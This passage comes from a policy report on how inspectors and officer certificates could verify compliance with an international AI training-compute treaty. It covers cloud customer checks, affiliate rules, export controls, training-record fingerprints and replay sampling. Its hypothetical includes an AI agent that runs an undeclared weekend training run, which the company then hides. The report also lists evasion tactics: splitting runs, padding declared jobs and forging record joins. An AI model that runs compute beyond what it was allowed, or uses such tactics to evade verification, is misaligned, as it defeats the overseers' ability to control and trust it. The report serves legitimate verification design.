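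Each year the provider would have certified that its programme for checking customers complied with the rule and was up to date, and stated how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. That figure is useful because a report of no failures among thousands of foreign customers could mean either that the provider's checks were very good or that it wasn't doing them.

The proposal also contained a limited version of the guarantee. A provider would have had to report any foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks, if the provider had "knowledge" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer if a provider wilfully avoided the facts. Knowing or intentional violations could have brought criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely have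 brought civil penalties. An AI agreement could borrow this approach, because it doesn't require providers to vouch for activity they cannot see.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the reports on training runs, but the identity checks were based mainly on a different order, from January 2021.

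The AI Diffusion Rule, a later American rule, dealt with cloud customers through export controls. It took effect on 13 January 2025, with most compliance due by 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. Kharon, a trade-risk research firm, reported that the Trump administration later announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. At the same time, the Commerce Department warned that providing cloud services to train models for companies headquartered in China may require a licence if the provider knows, from public information or from the customer, of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

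Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned in February that nothing would prevent the current or a later administration from enforcing the Diffusion Rule after all. It also noted that the government had applied many of the rule's customer-check requirements anyway, in agreements with particular countries or as conditions in particular cases. American providers may therefore already have to check customers under individual deals, but those deals are not a general rule that a treaty partner could read and rely on.

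Heim and colleagues propose a larger role for providers, who would keep records, check customers' claims, and refuse to supply a large training run until the customer showed that it had notified the government. Refusal has an advantage over a certificate alone because it can stop a run before it starts. But a provider that can cut off a customer needs clear rules about when to do so, especially if the two companies compete.

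### Privacy and small providers

Customers may object that a list of who rents computing power is sensitive. Heim and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously: China's 2017 law requiring companies to assist its intelligence services when directed, and orders that gave the US government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They propose privacy-preserving standards, particularly confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the provider so that no government could force the provider to hand them over. This would protect customers' work, but not the list of customers. A high threshold would keep the list short, but the MIRI draft's thresholds are low, and a university laboratory could easily use 1,400 chip-hours in a quarter.

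The national authority could partly solve this by giving each large customer a number. Providers would certify hours against these numbers, and the authority could add up one customer's hours from several providers and pass the totals abroad. Foreign inspectors would learn a customer's name only if the total gave them a reason to ask. SB 1047 included another sensible protection by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information identifying an individual.

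Numbering customers would depart from the draft's rule that the secretariat passes on everything unfiltered. It would also fail if a customer obtained several numbers through shell companies, so providers would still have to find out who controls an account, much as banks do.

Small providers complain instead about cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. Those ranges are too wide to be much help in judging the burden on any one company, but the estimates for individual tasks are more helpful. Identifying a customer and keeping the records would take about 20 minutes on average, and the annual certification would take 8 to 24 hours.

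The Bureau decided against exempting small companies because attackers would use them. The case against an exemption is even stronger under an AI agreement with low thresholds, because a provider with only ten H100s can supply 21,840 chip-hours in a quarter, enough for three reportable runs at 40 percent utilisation. Exempting small customers is better than exempting small providers. A provider that rents out chips for a few hours at a time would then have almost nothing to put in Annex P. The law could let other small resellers adopt a larger provider's identification programme, as the Bureau proposed for American resellers.

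### Measuring totals without seeing the work

Trade secrets are a harder problem, partly because several large cloud providers also build AI models. Chip-hours reveal the size and timing of a customer's work but not its methods, and the provider already needs them for billing. More precise measurements would reveal more about the work.

| Method | What the provider learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
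| Billing records | An upper limit on computation | Too generous for long rentals |
| Counters on the chips | The operations actually performed | Needs access to the machines, and may hint at the customer's methods |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Power does not rise in proportion to computation |
| Network traffic volumes | Which machines worked together | Patterns change as training methods change |

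None of these requires the provider to read code. But even the counters give only an upper limit on the operations in a single run, since the provider can't tell whether all the operations counted belonged to that run.

Providers can use software to try to classify the work from such readings. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten model designs. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even at that accuracy, a provider with 2,000 large jobs in a quarter would misjudge about 100. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. A provider should question the customer about a suspicious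 pattern, but should not certify a violation based on the pattern alone.

Restricting what chips can do may work better than trying to infer how they were used. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Each set could still run a finished model and send out its answers, but the sets could not efficiently train a model together. A provider could certify that these limits were in place without knowing anything about the workloads. At 40 percent utilisation, one set of 128 H100s would pass the draft's reporting threshold in just over two days but would need about 229 days to reach its ceiling.

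More ambitious methods would check the work itself and disclose only the result. Confidential computing relies on a protected area that some chips, including the H100, already have. X might use it to prove how much computation a training run used while keeping the code secret. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these techniques in commercial use, and that researchers have explored them less for training than for checking finished models. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, inspected in advance by both sides, that could check the data passing between chips against the customer's declarations. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

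If these methods mature, a provider could sign something close to the guarantee for customers who agree to use them. Until then, its officer should certify the hours, the customer checks and any mismatches, and leave X's chief executive to certify what the chips were doing.

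## Subsidiaries, affiliates and training abroad

Developer X's chief executive signs for "the company", and so far that has included the 500 chips at X's foreign subsidiary. But company law generally treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person with its own property and officers. Unless the implementing law provides otherwise, X's lawyers could argue that those chips belong to the subsidiary and that X's certificate need not cover them.

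Suppose X trains one model on all three of its clusters at once, for 5.85 days at 40 percent utilisation. The clusters exchange parameter updates over the internet.

| Cluster | Chips | FLOP | Who declares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4,000 | 8 × 10^23 | X |
| Rented | 1,000 | 2 × 10^23 | X |
| Foreign subsidiary | 500 | 1 × 10^23 | The subsidiary, to its own government |
| Whole run | 5,500 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Nobody |

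No site exceeds the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The home and rented clusters together come to 9.998 × 10^23 before rounding, just under the ceiling. X could truthfully declare that combined figure at home, and the subsidiary could truthfully declare its own abroad, but the group would have trained a model 10 percent over the limit.

The illustrative certificate covers chips that the company "owned, rented or controlled". Including "controlled" only helps if the law defines what it means to control chips that another company owns. X clearly controls its subsidiary because it holds a 60 percent stake. If X sold an 11 percent stake to a friendly investor, it would hold 49 percent and probably still direct the subsidiary's decisions.

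### Five possible tests

An implementing law could use any of five tests to decide which other companies X answers for (the definitions are this report's illustration):

- Majority ownership: X holds more than half of the other company's shares.
- Actual control: X can decide what the other company trains, through votes, board seats or a contract.
- Shared funding: X pays for a substantial part of the computing.
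- Shared staff: people who work for X help to design or run the training.
- Use of the model: X receives the parameters, or an exclusive right to use the model.

The table below applies them to five arrangements. In the joint venture, X and a rival each own half of a company, and each can veto its training runs. In the minority investment, X holds 20 percent of a start-up, pays most of its computing bills and has exclusive rights to its models. The contractor trains a model to X's specification for a fee. In the spin-off, X moves a research team into a new company and gives all the shares to X's own shareholders. In the last arrangement, X buys the parameters of a finished model from an unrelated developer.

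| Arrangement | Majority ownership | Actual control | Shared funding | Shared staff | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | No | Unclear, since X has only a veto | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Minority investment | No | Perhaps, through the contract | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contractor | No | Yes, over this run | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Spin-off | No | Only if one shareholder controls both companies | No | At first | Only if X keeps a licence |
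| Purchased model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply, but it misses all five. Lowering the threshold to "at least half" would cover the joint venture. A control test comes closer to what matters, but two honest lawyers could disagree about whether a start-up that depends on X for computing is free to refuse X's requests.

The test of use covers the most arrangements, but it is unfair to the buyer of a finished model. Say an unrelated developer used 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model, and X bought it and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^22. The total is 1.04 × 10^24, yet both runs are within the draft's limits, and X had no part in the larger one. The case would be different if X had ordered the model in advance, because the seller would then be a contractor. A contract that predates the training would be good evidence of such an order.

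Counting computation by model, as already suggested for Annex B, would remove part of the difficulty. Annex B would list every company and site that contributed, so it would show X's run as 1.1 × 10^24 without any test of ownership. The law would still need ownership tests to determine who must supply the figures and who commits an offence if a figure is missing.

### How existing rules add companies together

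The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not law, defines a "large" developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer that spent $700 million would therefore meet the spending threshold if its sister company had spent $400 million.

The bill counts computation separately for each model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer" applies afterwards, but this definition does not mention affiliates. If a subsidiary did the fine-tuning, its parent could argue that the extra operations do not count. But a company qualifies as a developer if it "initiated" a model's training, which would probably cover a company that hired a contractor to do the training.

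The bill's definition of an affiliate is also oddly narrow. The July text describes companies that control one another, or have a common controller, "through an intermediary". American statutes more often cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would include a subsidiary's subsidiary but exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is presumably a drafting error, and a court might interpret the definition more broadly, but a defence lawyer in a criminal case would raise it. The bill's definitions do not explain "control" either.

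Under American sanctions law, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the Commerce Department modelled its own affiliates rule on this approach.

The affiliates rule concerns exports. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, and a listed company could formerly avoid them by buying through a legally separate subsidiary. Under the rule, published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), the restrictions extend automatically to any foreign company that listed organisations own by at least 50 percent. Three features would be useful in an AI law:

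- Stakes add up. Two listed owners with 30 and 20 percent together reach the threshold.
- Coverage passes down a chain. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains, a company that the rule covers only because of its owners counts as a restricted owner itself. If X's 60 percent subsidiary held half of another company, a similar AI rule would cover that company too, although X's share of it works out at only 30 percent.
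- Ignorance is not an excuse. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes a duty on exporters who know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much. They must find out or apply for a licence.

The rule would still not cover X's minority investment. National Law Review notes that the rule depends on ownership and does not automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats or management rights. The rule also excludes American companies, which makes sense for export controls but not for an AI law, where domestic companies matter most.

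The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but Commerce suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule is due to return then unless the two governments extend their truce again.

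A government evidently can trade away a rule about affiliates for something else it wants. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore write into the treaty the test for which affiliates a company's certificate covers, so that no party can quietly narrow it as a favour to a trading partner.

### States outside the agreement

If the subsidiary's country has not joined the agreement, its government has no duty to ask the subsidiary for figures, let inspectors in or punish anyone for lying. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

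X's home state can usually make it a crime for its own citizens to take part in a prohibited training run anywhere in the world. This would cover X's chief executive if they are a citizen, but not local engineers. A suspect who stays abroad may also be beyond extradition.

Regulating the parent company, X, is more useful because X and its assets are in the home country. The law could require X to obtain its subsidiary's logs and punish X if it fails. But the host country may forbid the subsidiary to send the logs abroad, or the minority owners may object. The law should put that risk on X by forbidding it to hold a controlling stake in any company that does reportable training in a non-party state, unless X can produce the logs. X would then have to agree on access to the logs with its partners before installing the chips.

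The home state may also control the supply of chips, including to data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that China is among those countries. The rule is aimed at foreign rivals' access to American chips and does not implement an AI agreement.

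The new rule follows a group across borders better than a count of shares does, because a company cannot change its ultimate parent's headquarters by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which can come from one data centre or from several linked ones that share work. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If X were Chinese, its rental of 1,000 chips from a foreign provider would exceed the threshold.

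The controls continue after the sale, so if a foreign data centre later begins to supply that much computing to a company of this kind, its owner or operator needs American permission. An AI agreement could similarly require, as a condition on every exported chip, that nobody use it for an undeclared run.

But it is uncertain how well this would stand up in court. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule had prohibited this all along. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote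 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed the bill. The implementing law should grant this authority expressly, because a treaty partner can't rely on a power that a judge may strike down.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, so the government can no longer revive that rule's worldwide licence requirements just by starting to enforce them.

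Scher and colleagues would rely heavily on controlling the supply of chips. Their draft provides for export controls on AI chips and on what factories need to make them. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a coalition that included their home states could cut off most of the supply. The coalition could also use sanctions and visa bans against reluctant states, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

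Export controls do nothing about chips that have already arrived, though. The subsidiary's 500 chips, running alone at 40 percent utilisation, would reach the ceiling in about 58 days. A non-party state with its own chip factories would be even harder to deal with.

The officer certificate can help with the part of this problem that involves X. The implementing law could forbid X's group to send chips to non-party states or do reportable training there, unless the host state admits inspectors. The officer would then certify that the group had done neither. An inspector can check the statement about chips against customs records and purchase orders, most of which are held in the home country. Finding a training run by an unrelated company in a non-party state would still take intelligence work.

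### One certificate for the whole group

The simplest way to close the gap in X's declarations is to require one certificate for the whole group, with a list of the companies it leaves out. X's certificate could have two more statements (again, only an illustration):

> 6. "The company" in this certificate includes every company in which it holds at least half of the shares, directly or through others, and every company whose training runs it can direct.
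>
> 7. Annex E lists every other company in which the group holds at least a fifth of the shares. It also lists any company that did reportable training with the group's money, chips or staff, or that supplied the group with a model's parameters. For each, Annex E gives the reason for its exclusion and names the officer, if any, who certifies its declarations.

This arrangement makes an omission easier to prove. If X's officer leaves the joint venture out of both the certificate and Annex E, share registers and bank records can show that Annex E is false, even before anyone inspects the joint venture's chips. If X sells 11 percent of its subsidiary, the subsidiary moves into Annex E with X still holding 49 percent, a change that an inspector will want to examine.

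A list of exclusions also shows the authority which training runs no officer has certified. If X's start-up is in a non-party state and has no certifying officer, the authority can learn this from Annex E without having to ask. The start-up's investors and partners may consider some of this information confidential, but the authority needs only the names, stakes and contributions, not the business plans.

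A large conglomerate could own hundreds of companies that have nothing to do with AI. It should be able to cover them all with a one-line statement that they have no AI chips and rent no computing for training.

The more serious objection is that officers would be answerable for companies they do not run. X's chief executive can send a team into the home data centre at any time, but not into a joint venture where a rival has equal rights. Criminal liability normally depends on what a person did or knew, so it seems unjust to hold officers liable for logs kept by people they do not control.

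The objection is fairly weak for companies that X controls. If the subsidiary's logs were false and X's chief executive relied on them in good faith, the person to prosecute would be the head of the subsidiary, who signed for them. X can also dismiss that person, which no foreign inspector can do.

The objection is much stronger for the joint venture, the start-up and the contractor. X's officer should certify only X's side of those relationships: the money, chips and staff X supplied, the models it received, and what it asked about their training. Hiding a joint project would still be risky, because the officer would have to lie about X's own payments. X can also make its funding conditional on receiving the logs. If a partner refuses, Annex E should record the refusal.

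The word "direct" in the sixth statement brings back the vagueness of a control test, and nobody should go to prison over a reasonable disagreement about board rights. The law could therefore allow X to ask the authority in advance whether a company belongs in the group, and protect an officer who disclosed the facts and followed the answer. In doubtful cases where X had not asked, listing the company in Annex E with an honest description should also be a defence.

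If X sells its subsidiary on day 60 of a quarter, X's certificate should still cover the first 60 days, and the sale contract should preserve X's access to the logs from that period. A spin-off should stay in Annex E for perhaps a year, or for as long as it shares staff or computing with X, because a team that leaves X can quickly finish the same model under a new name.

Some corporate groups will still find a structure that passes every test on paper. Tax authorities face the same problem, and some respond by looking at what an arrangement achieves instead of its form. An AI authority could have a similar power to declare that several companies are one developer and count their training runs together. The declaration should apply only to future certificates, since an officer who had already signed could not have known how the authority would later classify the group.

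## How inspectors use signed certificates

A group-wide certificate gives inspectors one document to test against records. They could test an unsigned declaration the same way, but a signature matters when they find a discrepancy. It fixes the company's account on a particular date, so Developer X cannot later claim that another version was the real one. It also identifies a person who claimed to have made an inquiry and can't easily refer the inspectors to another department. Because lying on the certificate is punishable by prison, that person owes the inspectors an explanation as well as a corrected figure.

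In the example that follows, X's chief executive heard about the AI agent's weekend run on day 70, left it out of Annex B and signed the certificate. Someone at X relabelled the job in the logs as a maintenance test. Inspectors arrive three weeks after the filing date without knowing any of this.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors apply two tests, correctness and completeness. X's certificate fails the completeness test because it leaves out a run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes three ways inspectors cope with the difficulty of showing that nothing is missing.

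Inspectors start with declared sites and activities, where the claims are definite, and search separately for omissions. They also rely on compute accounting, which works only if they know about all the chips, since secret chip production would make the total misleading.

The history of nuclear inspection suggests that inspectors need outside help to find omissions. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

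### Counting the chips

The inspectors first compare Annex A with delivery records. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that 4,064 chips went to X's home data centre, while Annex A lists 4,000. The finance chief, who signed for that annex, explains that 64 chips failed and X sent them back. The inspectors ask for the return papers and check the serial numbers, because 64 working chips at 40 percent utilisation could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, which is twenty times the reporting threshold.

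Inspectors then pick serial numbers from Annex A at random and ask to see the chips. This also shows whether X has secretly sold any.

Trade records make it harder to hide chips from the start. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But they also note that customs data would miss old chips and chips a country makes itself, and that a buyer can hide payments behind shell companies.

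To check the 1,000 rented chips, the inspectors compare Annex A with the cloud provider's certificate. If the provider reports 1,200, at least one of the two officers has signed a false statement.

### Closing the balance of chip-hours

X's home cluster had 8,736,000 chip-hours in the quarter, and X has to explain all of them. The figures below are invented.

| Use | Chip-hours declared | Compared with | Result |
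|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 561,600 | Training records | Match |
| Weekly fine-tuning | 73,000 | Training records | Match |
| Small experiments | 2,150,000 | Job logs | Match |
| Running finished models | 5,010,000 | Customer traffic and bills | No matching traffic for 40,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 941,400 | Power meters | All 4,000 chips near full power for two hours one Saturday |

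X's own figures add up exactly, but this proves little because X could put any remainder in the last row. The comparisons leave 48,000 chip-hours in doubt. That is far too few for a run at the ceiling, which needs about 702,000, but enough for nearly seven reportable runs.

The Saturday reading covers 8,000 chip-hours. It could be innocent, because engineers do run chips hard to test them after a repair.

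A more careful company would hide a run inside a job that ought to use a lot of power. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate a declared job. The company could claim to have run the job more times than it did, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. It could also declare that it ran a large model when it had found a way to predict the answers with less computation. Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs, examine the code and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues think padded code would be the hardest to catch.

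Payroll records help inspectors check larger projects. If X pays thirty researchers to work on a model that does not appear in Annex B, the inspectors will want to know what those researchers trained. The records would not reveal the weekend run, because an agent did the work. Payroll also helps the inspectors decide whom to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a company's list of relevant staff against publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require.

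### Fingerprints of training records

Meters can show that X's chips ran for 5.85 days, but not what they trained. The evidence for that is in X's code, its data and the checkpoints it saved during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls this collection a training transcript. X won't want to hand it over, because it contains some of the company's most valuable secrets. But if X keeps it until somebody asks for it, X has months to rewrite it.

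A digital fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, deals with both problems. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, while a change of one letter gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or make a second file that produces it. The procedure has four steps:

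1. X attaches to its certificate a fingerprint of each checkpoint and each batch of training data.
2. X keeps the files, and the authority holds only the fingerprints.
3. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random and ask for the files behind them.
4. X loads those files into a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the ones X filed.

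Under Cankaya's proposal, a developer fails outright if a file is missing or does not match. X's chief scientist, who certified the description of the recorded runs, would have to explain why.

A match proves only that X has not changed the files since filing, and X might have falsified them before then. Shavit therefore suggested that developers commit to the data and settings at the start of training, which X could do in its pre-run certificate. X could not then invent data to fit a result it had not yet seen. This is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its data during training.

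Filing early also helps the inspectors because X must commit itself before it knows how they will test the records. Shavit thinks inspectors should keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, and Cankaya points out that they can recheck old records when they have better software. The main drawback is storage, since each checkpoint can take up terabytes and X has to keep them all until the inspectors have finished.

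### Repeating a sample of the training

Inspectors can repeat part of the training to check whether the records were accurate in the first place. Repeating all of it would use as much computation as the original run, so the trusted cluster starts from one checkpoint and trains on the recorded data, and the inspectors compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two will differ slightly even if X was honest, because chips introduce small random errors, so the inspectors have to accept a near match.

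The number of stretches to repeat is roughly

samples = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the chance of detection the inspectors want and q is the share of stretches that X falsified. If X saved a checkpoint every 15 minutes, its run has about 560 stretches of 1,000 chip-hours each. If X falsified a tenth of them, the inspectors need to repeat 22 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. That takes about 4 percent of the original computation.

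If X falsified only one stretch, however, the same sample would miss it 96 percent of the time, and one false stretch may be all X needs. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a company joins the records of different runs, so that only the join is false. They favour running tests that need little computation on every stretch, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters.

X could also report one run as several. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would look lawful if X reported it as two runs of 6 × 10^23, with the second starting where the first ended. Shavit would require each new run to begin from random parameters that the inspectors can reproduce. Fine-tuning has to start from an existing model, so for those runs Annex B should name the parent model and state how much computation was used to train it.

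These tests are still immature. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had proved such methods secure, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues found only limited experiments. If X passes, inspectors have decent evidence that its records are genuine, but a skilled forgery might also pass.

Repeating training runs also tests only the runs that X recorded. To find unrecorded runs, Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of a model in its memory. Inspectors would sample chips, and X would have to produce a training record to explain each fingerprint. Under Shavit's assumptions, inspectors would need about 600 chip inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run at the ceiling on X's 4,000 home chips, even if X spread the run thinly over the year. Many chips already in use lack the security features this method would need.

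### Letting staff read the claims

Few employees see what their employer tells the government, so an engineer may know about a training run without knowing that the company has hidden it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees view some of these statements confidentially. A signed certificate suits this purpose because, unlike a statement that X "takes its obligations seriously", it makes claims definite enough to contradict. An engineer who worked on a training run missing from Annex B can tell inspectors that the annex is incomplete.

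In one version of the proposal, the company loads the relevant claims onto a computer in a building that the verifier guards. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The verifier takes a digital fingerprint of the claims to confirm that they match what the company has declared elsewhere. The company must send relevant staff regularly, and every visit lasts the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out.

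The case for relying on staff is that large models need many people. Baker and colleagues give the number of contributors that three developers listed publicly:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft's staff) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people who could notice a violation, such as data-centre maintenance staff.

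Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator could use a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance, and that automation may reduce the number of people involved. One remedy they mention is to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody could remove that training, but they would then be another potential witness.

The counts in the table cover the development of whole models. At X, only the researcher, the head of infrastructure and the chief executive were connected with the weekend run, and the researcher never asked how the agent had improved the model. The researcher might still notice when reading Annex B that no listed run explains Monday's better score.

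Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money and the American securities regulator's programme awarded them $83 million. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

Inspectors can also interview people who have not volunteered anything. Staff who have agreed on a false story may struggle to tell it consistently, though nobody knows how often they would fail. Both sides can agree on the permitted questions in advance to protect trade secrets. For research bans, *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests interviewing researchers and also placing permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations.

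### Questions for the officer

The inspectors have three differences to resolve. The return papers account for the 64 chips, and X's internal records show that its own staff used the models for the 40,000 chip-hours without customer traffic. The two hours on Saturday are still unresolved.

The inspectors start with the head of infrastructure, who certified that the logs were complete, and leave the chief executive until last. They send the chief executive a written description of the discrepancy, together with the signed statement that no other run took place, and set a deadline for a reply.

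If the chief executive produces the repair order and the test results, the inspectors can close the matter. If the chief executive admits to the run, X can correct Annex B but doesn't get the protection for prompt corrections, because the authority asked first. If the chief executive insists that it was a test but has no documents, the inspectors have a second definite claim to compare with the researcher's account and the improved model.

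The signature helps most in this exchange. Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch in the records alone whether it came from a fault or from deception, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that reliably separates the two. The answer may depend on what somebody at X knew, and the certificate identifies the person to ask first. Without a signatory, X could send a different spokesperson with a new explanation to each meeting.

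Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification, then looks more closely at the suspicious facility, and may ask for more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. A closer look at the home cluster would be enough for two unexplained hours.

### When the officer refuses to answer

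The chief executive might refuse to answer. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues mention a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a guilty company could avoid every inspection by refusing to cooperate.

Iraq in the 1990s shows the danger of taking the presumption too far. Saddam Hussein obstructed the United Nations Special Commission, which was checking Iraq's disarmament. According to Harack and colleagues, he feared that inspections would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers could use the information to attack his regime. Inspectors who were denied access could not tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or details of Saddam's personal security. Cankaya cites the later, overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating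 on ambiguous evidence.

X's chief executive may likewise refuse to cooperate for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or following a cautious lawyer's advice. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. The authority could then refuse to approve X's next training run until X cooperated, without having to conclude that X had hidden a run.

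### Inspection findings in a criminal trial

Inspectors' need for quick answers can conflict with prosecutors' need for evidence that will hold up at trial. Once a prosecution is possible, a sensible lawyer will tell the chief executive to stop talking, and may tell the head of infrastructure the same.

The implementing law can reduce this conflict by requiring the company to produce its records even if its officers stay silent, although some countries also give companies a right not to incriminate themselves. It can also protect truthful answers in these interviews, as British law protects truthful answers to Ofcom. If the authority decides to refer a case to prosecutors, it should tell the officer before asking anything else, because officers who suspect that every inspection is a secret criminal investigation will not cooperate with any of them.

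Secrecy can also make a prosecution harder. To protect X's methods, the trusted cluster might report only whether X complied, which Baker and colleagues describe as the minimum output. The inspectors may also want to keep their tests secret so that other companies can't prepare for them. But a fair trial normally lets the defence challenge the evidence, and its experts can hardly challenge a yes-or-no result from a secret test. A judge could let them examine the test in private. If the first clue came from a foreign intelligence agency, however, that agency may prefer to let the case fail rather than reveal its source.

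Rules of evidence vary, and a court might reject a foreign inspector's notes or doubt who had handled a copied log. Prosecutors would therefore do better to use the inspectors' findings as leads and build the case on ordinary documents and witnesses. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously. An official from X's own country could do the same and collect a second copy of each record under domestic rules. Fingerprints would also help by showing that the log in court is the one X held when the chief executive signed.

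At X, the log would prove that the job ran, and the researcher could testify that the model improved that weekend. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the chief executive knew. An inspection can help with that only if the head of infrastructure gave the day 70 warning in writing or agrees to testify.

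## The precedent of anti-money-laundering officers

When Developer X's chief executive certifies that no undeclared run took place, they are vouching that none is hidden among millions of chip-hours. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, in which criminals move money from crime through a series of accounts to disguise where it came from. Most payments are legitimate, and launderers try to make theirs look the same.

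American anti-money-laundering law mainly requires a bank to find out who its customers are, monitor their transactions, report suspicious ones to the federal government, and put a qualified person in charge of compliance. Software compares payments with known patterns of laundering and raises an alert when it finds a match. An analyst investigates the alert, and the bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. A separate system checks payments against sanctions lists before they go through.

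Launderers often split a large sum into small payments under several names, much as X could split a training run to keep each part below the threshold. In one extreme case, some 25 to 30 people linked to a Russian criminal network opened 8,359 accounts before Block, the company that runs the payment service Cash App, detected them, according to *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025), an order against Block by the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS).

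### New York's Part 504

In December 2015, NYDFS proposed a rule, Part 504, that would have made compliance officers certify their institutions' monitoring every year. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2016), the proposal covered banks chartered in New York, New York branches of foreign banks, and the state's check cashers and money transmitters. NYDFS had found weak monitoring in several investigations and attributed it partly to poor oversight by senior managers.

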